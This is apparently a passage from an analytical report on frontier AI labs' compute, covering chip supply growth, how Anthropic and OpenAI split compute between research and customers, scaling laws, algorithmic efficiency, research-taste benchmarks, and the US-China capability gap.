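Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, so their growth must slow unless the whole industry builds faster. For the labs' compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the world's stock would have to grow fourfold as well. Each dollar buys roughly 30–49% more computing power every year, so spending on chips and data centres would have to grow about 2.7- to 3.1-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach at least $7 trillion in 2029, or about 7% of what the world economy produces today.

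Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases and power contracts that will provide capacity only later. Alphabet alone has raised its plan to $195–205 billion, according to Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the frontier labs.

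The stock of computing power would keep growing in a slowdown. If it has just tripled in a year, two-thirds of it is new, and adding the same amount each year would still increase it by 67% in the first year and 40% in the second. Chips would also keep improving, and labs can do new research on a fleet of fixed size. But labs could no longer count on having four times as much compute every year.

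### Growth in 2026

Worldwide, quarterly AI chip sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its quarter in July.

Total sales grew 2.6-fold in a year, from 12 million H100e by June 2025 to about 31 million by June 2026. Sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 were about 4.5 million H100e, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from that level, the world total will be a little over 50 million at the end of 2026.

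Shipments from a single supplier grow much less smoothly than the world total. Epoch AI reported that Google's TPU shipments were just under 1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and about the same in the second quarter of 2026, then doubled to 2 million in the third. If world sales followed the trend above, TPUs made up about 22% of them that quarter, the same share as at the end of 2025. The jump therefore looks more like TPUs catching up with the world trend than like the trend speeding up.

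Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the latest quarter, more than triple the year before, and that the company forecasts $21.7 billion for the next. Many of the chips will go to OpenAI and Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a financing partnership meant to provide the two labs with more than 20 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2028, about six times what they had together at the end of 2025. Broadcom has also begun shipping the first chip designed by OpenAI. Epoch's estimate of the world total doesn't count OpenAI's chips, so it will start to miss some frontier compute unless Epoch adds them.

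Spending at both labs is still growing faster than the world's compute. But Anthropic's share of compute has probably risen less than its spending suggests, partly because the SpaceX capacity is expensive. Its bills for the third quarter of 2026 imply something like 2.3 to 3.0 million H100e, or 6–8% of the about 36 million that chipmakers had sold by then, compared with 6% at the end of 2025.

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in May some outside analysts expected it to reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If all the new power went to chips as efficient as the GB200, OpenAI would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. That would be 11–13% of all the compute sold, up from 9% a year earlier.

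The labs' share would also approach its limit sooner if the world's compute grew more slowly. If the labs' compute still grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double in a year and a half instead of two and a half years.

### How an earlier forecast is faring

The compute forecast by AI 2027, from April 2025, used OpenAI as its example of a leading company with 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. The forecast's H100-equivalent is almost identical to the one used here, so the numbers can be compared directly:

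| | Forecast, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | a little over 50 million, if the trend holds |
| Leading company's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 9% (OpenAI, as a share of chips sold) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned |

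So far the forecast has been close for the leading company and too low for the world total. It was less accurate for individual companies. For example, it predicted that xAI would add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, about three times what the company seems to have added.

Compute has kept closer to the AI 2027 scenario's schedule than overall AI progress did in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's creators at the AI Futures Project, estimates that overall progress ran at 58–66% of the pace the scenario depicted, and forecasts that growth in training compute will slow.

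The forecast for the end of 2027 is harder to meet now that the world total is running ahead. If the total reaches about 125 million H100e, a 15–20% share would be 19 to 25 million, and OpenAI's compute would have to grow 3.3- to 3.8-fold a year from the end of 2025. OpenAI plans internally for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts of GB200s would provide about 14.5 million H100e, or 12% of the world total. At the better efficiency that AI 2027 assumed for 2027, the same power would provide about 22 million, or 17%. Whether OpenAI reaches the forecast range therefore depends heavily on how efficient Rubin and rival chips are, and how many of them OpenAI can get in time.

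## How labs divide compute between research, training and customers

OpenAI will probably have many more chips by the end of 2027, but it will use some of them to serve users. Expecting a lab with more chips to have more capable models assumes that it puts more compute into improving them. Labs use chips for final training runs, experiments and serving customers. They also use them to generate synthetic data, which existing models write for later models to learn from, and to run models for their own staff and agents, for example to write code.

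### What the accounts show

Anthropic spreads its compute bill over three lines of its accounts: the cost of revenue (mostly running Claude for paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to work out limits on each use:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
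| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The figure for paying customers is an upper limit, presumably because the cost of revenue includes some expenses other than compute. The last row is a lower limit because it is what remains after subtracting both upper limits. Anthropic's bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods, and about 70% of the increase seems to have gone to training, research and internal use.

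The 66% includes everything Anthropic's staff use Claude for, not just research. The split also reflects a shortage of chips. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), so it would probably have served more customers with more compute.

At OpenAI, by contrast, research's share of compute spending fell. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent $1.8 billion on running models for users, about a quarter of its compute bill, and $5 billion on research and development. In 2025, only about half of the compute budget went to research.

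The 2024 estimate comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the final quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion as one year's portion of a research compute cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the R&D compute total $5 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the total is $6 billion.

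### The small share of final training runs

Only a minority of the R&D money pays for the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's most expensive run of the period, by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Values in the middle of those ranges (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give about $390 million. Including the other released models brought the total to roughly $480 million.

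Denain and Wu then made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

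MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out all Hailuo models lowers the company's share to about 12%.

These are shares of spending, and a dollar buys more operations in a final run than in experiments, because experiments fail, restart and leave chips idle between attempts. If OpenAI's chips averaged 35% of peak speed in final runs and 15% in other R&D work, the final runs, which took 9.6% of R&D compute spending, would account for about 20% of R&D operations.

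A lab behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked elsewhere by reading papers, studying released models or training on other models' output. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. That fits MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai also trails the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

A growing research budget does not guarantee a larger final training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more for each new generation.

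Labs reveal almost nothing about how much compute goes to synthetic data or to internal use. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading lab will eventually use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 5–10% for running AI researchers. Training runs and outside customers would get about 20% each.

### A smaller stock with a larger research budget

The compute a lab devotes to improving its models is its stock multiplied by the share it keeps from customers. Suppose Lab A has 1.5 million H100e and Lab B has 1 million:

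1. Lab A uses 60% of its chips to serve customers. The other 40% is 600,000 H100e.
2. Lab B uses 30% to serve customers. The other 70% is 700,000 H100e.

Lab A has 50% more chips, but Lab B has 17% more compute for research and training.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have had similar amounts of research compute at the end of 2025, although OpenAI had 46% more compute in total on Epoch AI's central estimates. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 870,000, and 66% of Anthropic's 1.19 million is about 790,000, so OpenAI would have had only 10% more for research. If OpenAI's total was at the low end of Epoch's range, 1.25 million, Anthropic had more research compute. But if Anthropic had only about 1 million H100e, as its bills suggest, it had 660,000 for research, well below OpenAI's 870,000.

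This comparison applies Anthropic's split from early 2026 to its chips at the end of 2025 and treats shares of spending as shares of chips. OpenAI's lead has probably widened since. If half of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 goes to research, its research spending will average $12.5 billion per half-year, about twice Anthropic's $5.93 billion.

### Moving chips between uses

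A lab can change its split quickly. Anthropic manages its capacity as one pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Project Rainier, for example, switches from serving customers to training in the evenings.

Contracts limit which chips a lab can divide between research, training and customers, and may exclude those on which cloud companies run its models. Long contracts for chips that a lab rents directly can encourage research. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even when customers don't need all the chips, so using the spare ones for research adds little to its bill.

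How a lab divides its compute also depends on the type of chip, because engineers have to adapt software to each chip family before work can move between them. The newest chips have an advantage in long agent sessions, so a lab has a reason to reserve them for those sessions and run small experiments on older chips.

Large training runs also need fast connections between chips, as SpaceX's reported trouble at Colossus 1 showed. Small experiments and customer requests can run almost anywhere. A lab can therefore switch a training cluster to serving customers more easily than it can turn scattered inference chips into a training cluster.

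Customer demand is the most expensive constraint. The $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice was about half of its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune reports that the purchase was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic might have avoided some of that cost by moving chips from research to customers.

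Anthropic has a strong reason to protect its research compute even while customers are waiting. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### What research compute buys

How much a lab learns from its experiments depends on how well it chooses them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, a skill they call experimental research taste.

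TasteVal has eight open-ended problems of the kind AI researchers work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results, so the tested model's coding skill has little effect on its score. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

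Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs to reach a given result ÷ chip-hours the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, the highest of the 20 models tested, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

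The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent models are mainly reaching good results sooner.

The experiments were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found no entirely new component. The human submissions had none either, so the problems may not reward that kind of invention. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

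Frontier research is also harder to score quickly and reliably than these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts could see the score while they worked.

The 2.3 multiplier cannot be applied directly to a lab's whole fleet. It was measured on one chip running one experiment at a time, so it means finishing in less than half the time on the same hardware, not needing less than half the chips. TasteVal also supplies the problem, while a lab must decide which problems are worth solving. But if even part of the advantage carried over, it could easily outweigh a 10% difference in research compute.

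### Whether experiments or researchers limit progress

Once AI can do researchers' work, a lab can add researchers by running more copies of a model. How much this speeds up progress depends on whether the extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

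For example, suppose research labour and compute matter equally and a lab multiplies its labour by ten without adding compute. In the standard formula, its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, labs readily substitute compute for researchers, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

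But testing an idea for a larger model may take a larger experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which measures research compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run. By that measure, experiments became more expensive, and the estimate of σ fell to about zero.

A software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, is possible if σ is 2.58. If σ is near zero, it would require new ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

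The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI. This assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also fits poorly with Epoch AI's 2024 breakdown, in which OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs.

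That heavy spending on experiments is evidence that compute is a bottleneck, since labs would presumably run fewer experiments if thinking were a good substitute. TasteVal provides some evidence against this, because better choices got the same result from less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 think for much longer while its experiments ran. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, for 53% more total cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

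Some models of an intelligence explosion do not address whether a shortage of experiments would stop it. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only when AI labour can replace human labour.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors. Their own test avoids estimating σ. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips, which requires:

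return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The middle term, the increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that it is about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is below the threshold, though they think it is rising.

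Jaffe and Sherburn argue that this estimate leaves out the effect of better experiments. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point is like having about 15% more compute for experiments. If AI ran all of a lab's research and the trend held at frontier scale, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

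If human researchers still do part of the work and account for a third of research spending, progress no longer sustains itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If a lab with that salary share also spent as heavily on experiments as OpenAI did in 2024, its progress probably wouldn't sustain itself.

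Labs could produce much better evidence themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

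## Whether more compute makes more capable models

A lab that puts most of its chips into research gets better models only if using more compute on a model improves it, and there is strong evidence that it does. Its models may still be no better than those of a more skilled rival, because skill can make up for a modest disadvantage in compute, and sometimes a tenfold one.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, and researchers call the formulas for this scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

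loss = F + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. F is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model grew, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. Researchers find the other four constants by fitting the formula to experiments.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow at the same rate. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a lab with ten times as much compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. For a lab that does this, the law becomes simpler:

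loss − F is proportional to 1 ÷ compute^0.154

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's work. If F is 1.9 and a model has a loss of 2.9, ten times the compute would lower the loss to 2.60, a hundred times to 2.39 and a thousand times to 2.25. Each tenfold increase removes 30% of the remaining loss above F, so the improvements continue but get smaller.

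The exponent varies with the data and with how the text is split into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 in their own small experiments. Halving the gap between the loss and F takes about 90 times as much compute with Hoffmann's exponent and about 1,700 times as much with Gundlach's.

### From lower loss to better abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. A model can lower its loss by getting better at mathematics or by learning the style of legal documents, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two.

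Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36%. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A small change in how well a model predicts can therefore have a large effect or almost no effect on what it can do.

Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits such a curve to the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and are corrected for guessing. The paper estimates that ten times as much training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model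 that scored 20% would rise to 36%, one at 50% to 69%, and one at 90% to only 95%.

The effect was weaker among large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds by 3.0 in the half of models with the least compute and by 1.6 in the half with the most. Some of that difference may arise because outsiders have to guess the compute of many large closed models, and errors in those guesses make the effect look smaller than it is.

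A model with lower loss, meaning that it predicts unseen text better, can still score worse on tests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using a published recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025. The NeoX recipe predicted unseen text better than the older GPT-2 recipe but did worse on a set of ten fairly easy tests at the largest budget, though this may have been noise.

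### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Hoffmann's law describes pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text, but the internet holds a limited amount. Labs also use synthetic data, but Patel and Han did not test how well it replaces fresh human text, which they consider a crucial open question.

Since 2024, labs have put more compute into reinforcement learning and have let models reason at length before they answer. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning and other training to the base version of its V3 model. Epoch AI estimates total training compute at about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, an increase of less than a fifth.

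On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 from August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score among models without this kind of reasoning rose by only about 6 points a year, so R1's 6.6-point gain over V3 was more than a year of that progress, achieved with a small amount of extra compute. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the overall best score has risen by 14 points a year.

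OpenAI's models show the same pattern over a longer period. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 128.8, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 fifteen months later. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored only 137.6.

Using more compute to run a model also helps. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that do more work on each answer. In 2025, o3-pro scored 0.5 points above o3. The Pro version's lead was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Each score is uncertain by about 2 or 3 points, so the upward trend is only suggestive.

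It is harder to say how much of this progress came from compute rather than better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Labs also publish too little about reinforcement learning for outsiders to measure its trend. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that counts the switch to reasoning models as an improvement in method equivalent to as much as ten times the pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run.

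### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. Researchers combine it with the compute itself:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

If a new method reaches the same result as an old one with a third of the compute, its multiplier is 3. Adopting it helps a lab as much as tripling the compute in its training run.

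Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which is odd because the two models' algorithms are not very different. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that well-known estimates of three- or fourfold a year agree only by coincidence, because some measure efficiency in training a model and others in running one.

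An earlier estimate found that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They removed inventions one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also compared these models with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

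They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage, and Hoffmann's advice on balancing parameters and training text added another 3.7-fold gain. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny compute budget, all the inventions together gave only about a 20-fold gain.

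If this is right, better algorithms increase the advantage of labs with a lot of compute, because the same improvement helps them more. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the results for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

Patel and Han found that data mattered more than model design. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the best-known public data of 2019 to that of 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes gave only about a 15-fold gain, less than the 44-fold product of the two gains. Their models were small, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large ones. They think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

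The source of the gains affects how long a lab can stay ahead. Algorithms spread quickly through papers and staff who change jobs, while a lab can keep its data to itself.

### How much developers differ

Mertens and colleagues divided the differences in scores among 809 models into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, a lasting advantage for each developer, and a remainder specific to each model. Across the full sample, compute accounted for about a third of the variation, developers' advantages for about 14%, and the remainder for almost half.

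At the frontier, compute mattered much more. The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. On that scale, tenfold compute adds 0.79. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which subtracted 1.3. From these results, the paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

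The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run it has recorded. The chip numbers that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated GPT-4.5's cost imply only about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Using that figure in the same formula, compute would still contribute about 2.0 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the proprietary models whose compute figures came from the same source, and compute still dominated. But they left out reasoning models, and compute mattered less when they added the ten they had.

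Their frontier result also covers a much larger difference in compute than the one between rival labs. Even on the lower figure, GPT-4.5 used over 300 times as much compute as Llama 2, while OpenAI has less than three times as much as SpaceXAI. On the same formula, if one lab scores 70%, a rival with 50% more compute would score 73%. Two models from the same developer often differ in efficiency by far more than 50%. Models at the 90th percentile for efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, which is enough to raise a score from 70% to 89%.

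The developer estimates are too uncertain to show which frontier lab is the most skilled. By these estimates, xAI is about 13 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9, Google 6 and Meta 5, but for the first three, one standard error is a factor of seven or more.

Comparisons of individual models suggest that xAI used its compute inefficiently. Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Claude 3.3 × 10²⁵, yet Claude scored 141.8 on the capabilities index and Grok 3 scored 139.1. That summer, Grok 4 scored 146.9 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI marks the last two compute figures as speculative, but they would have to be off by a combined factor of more than seven for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok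 4.

Advantages in skill may not last, because rivals copy what works. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that labs with the most compute also copy and benefit from their smaller rivals' ideas. Those labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

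### Five labs compared

The table sets Epoch AI's compute estimates beside each lab's best score on the capabilities index.

| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Best model released by the end of 2025 | Best model released January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
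| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 154.3 (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 153.9 (Grok 4.5) |

At the end of 2025, the five labs ranked in the same order by capability as by compute, except that the last two were swapped. Seven months later, Anthropic had moved from third to first in capability. Of the 120 possible orders of five labs, 14 match the compute ranking at least as well as the 2026 scores do, so a match this good would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if compute had no effect.

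Some ranks are also nearly tied, in capability as well as compute. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were within 1 point of each other in 2026, and so were OpenAI and Anthropic.

Timing also makes the comparison harder. Chips that a lab had in December 2025 could help train a model for mid-2026, but they cannot explain the capability of one released in April 2025. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because labs with successful models earn and raise more money, which lets them buy more chips.

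The sizes of the gaps say more than the ranks. If labs use similar shares of their compute for training and are equally skilled, a rough formula gives the delay to expect from a shortage of compute:

lag in months = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Training compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold to tenfold, so effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's advantage in compute should put it less than half a month ahead of DeepMind, one to two months ahead of Anthropic, about two months ahead of Meta and three to four months ahead of SpaceXAI.

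OpenAI and Anthropic were level in July 2026, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were 7 to 8 points behind them. At a pace of 14 points a year, that is a lag of six to seven months. A shortage of compute could explain perhaps half of SpaceXAI's lag but almost none of Google's.

Second Thoughts' spring 2026 commentary *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* blames management, citing dysfunction and leadership changes at Meta, departures of key staff at xAI, and the many existing products that it says hold Google back. This is one observer's opinion, and such reasons are easy to find after the event. How labs divide their chips between research and other uses also matters, since Anthropic may have had nearly as much research compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

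Meta's recovery suggests that a large stock of chips can help a lab catch up after falling behind. At the end of 2025, Meta's best model was 22 points behind the leader, even though the lab had an estimated million H100e. According to Epoch AI, Meta had just reorganised around frontier AI and recruited top researchers with very large pay packages. Its next model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, about 6 points behind the best model then available. A comparison of compute and scores at a single date would not show this kind of unused potential.

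The lead between Anthropic and OpenAI kept changing, and which lab had the more capable model depended on the type of work. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra was well ahead in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same split in most generations of Claude.

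### The United States and China

Comparisons with Chinese labs are a better test of whether large differences in compute affect capability. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

China's own chip industry cannot close the gap soon. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. The estimate covers only new chips, so it leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese labs already own, rent abroad or obtain from smugglers.

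The gap in capability is much smaller. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader reached the follower's present level. It doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is harder to determine.

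The gap was at the short end of that range in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It scored 157.3, a level OpenAI had passed about four months earlier. K3 also scored higher than any model Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had released by then, though the margins of error overlap. Moonshot almost certainly had far less compute than any of them.

By the formula above, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be seven to ten months behind. The long-run average lag of seven months fits that range, but K3's four-month lag is shorter than compute alone would suggest. Moonshot may have better methods, or its model may be unusually good at the kinds of questions the benchmarks use. American labs suspect that distillation partly explains the shorter lag.

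Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for distilling a model without permission, at scale, on behalf of a foreign adversary. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers responsible.

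DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, compared with R1's 72%. Another with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% and 34%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A threefold saving would shorten the expected lag from 7–10 months to about 4–5 months, close to K3's lag.

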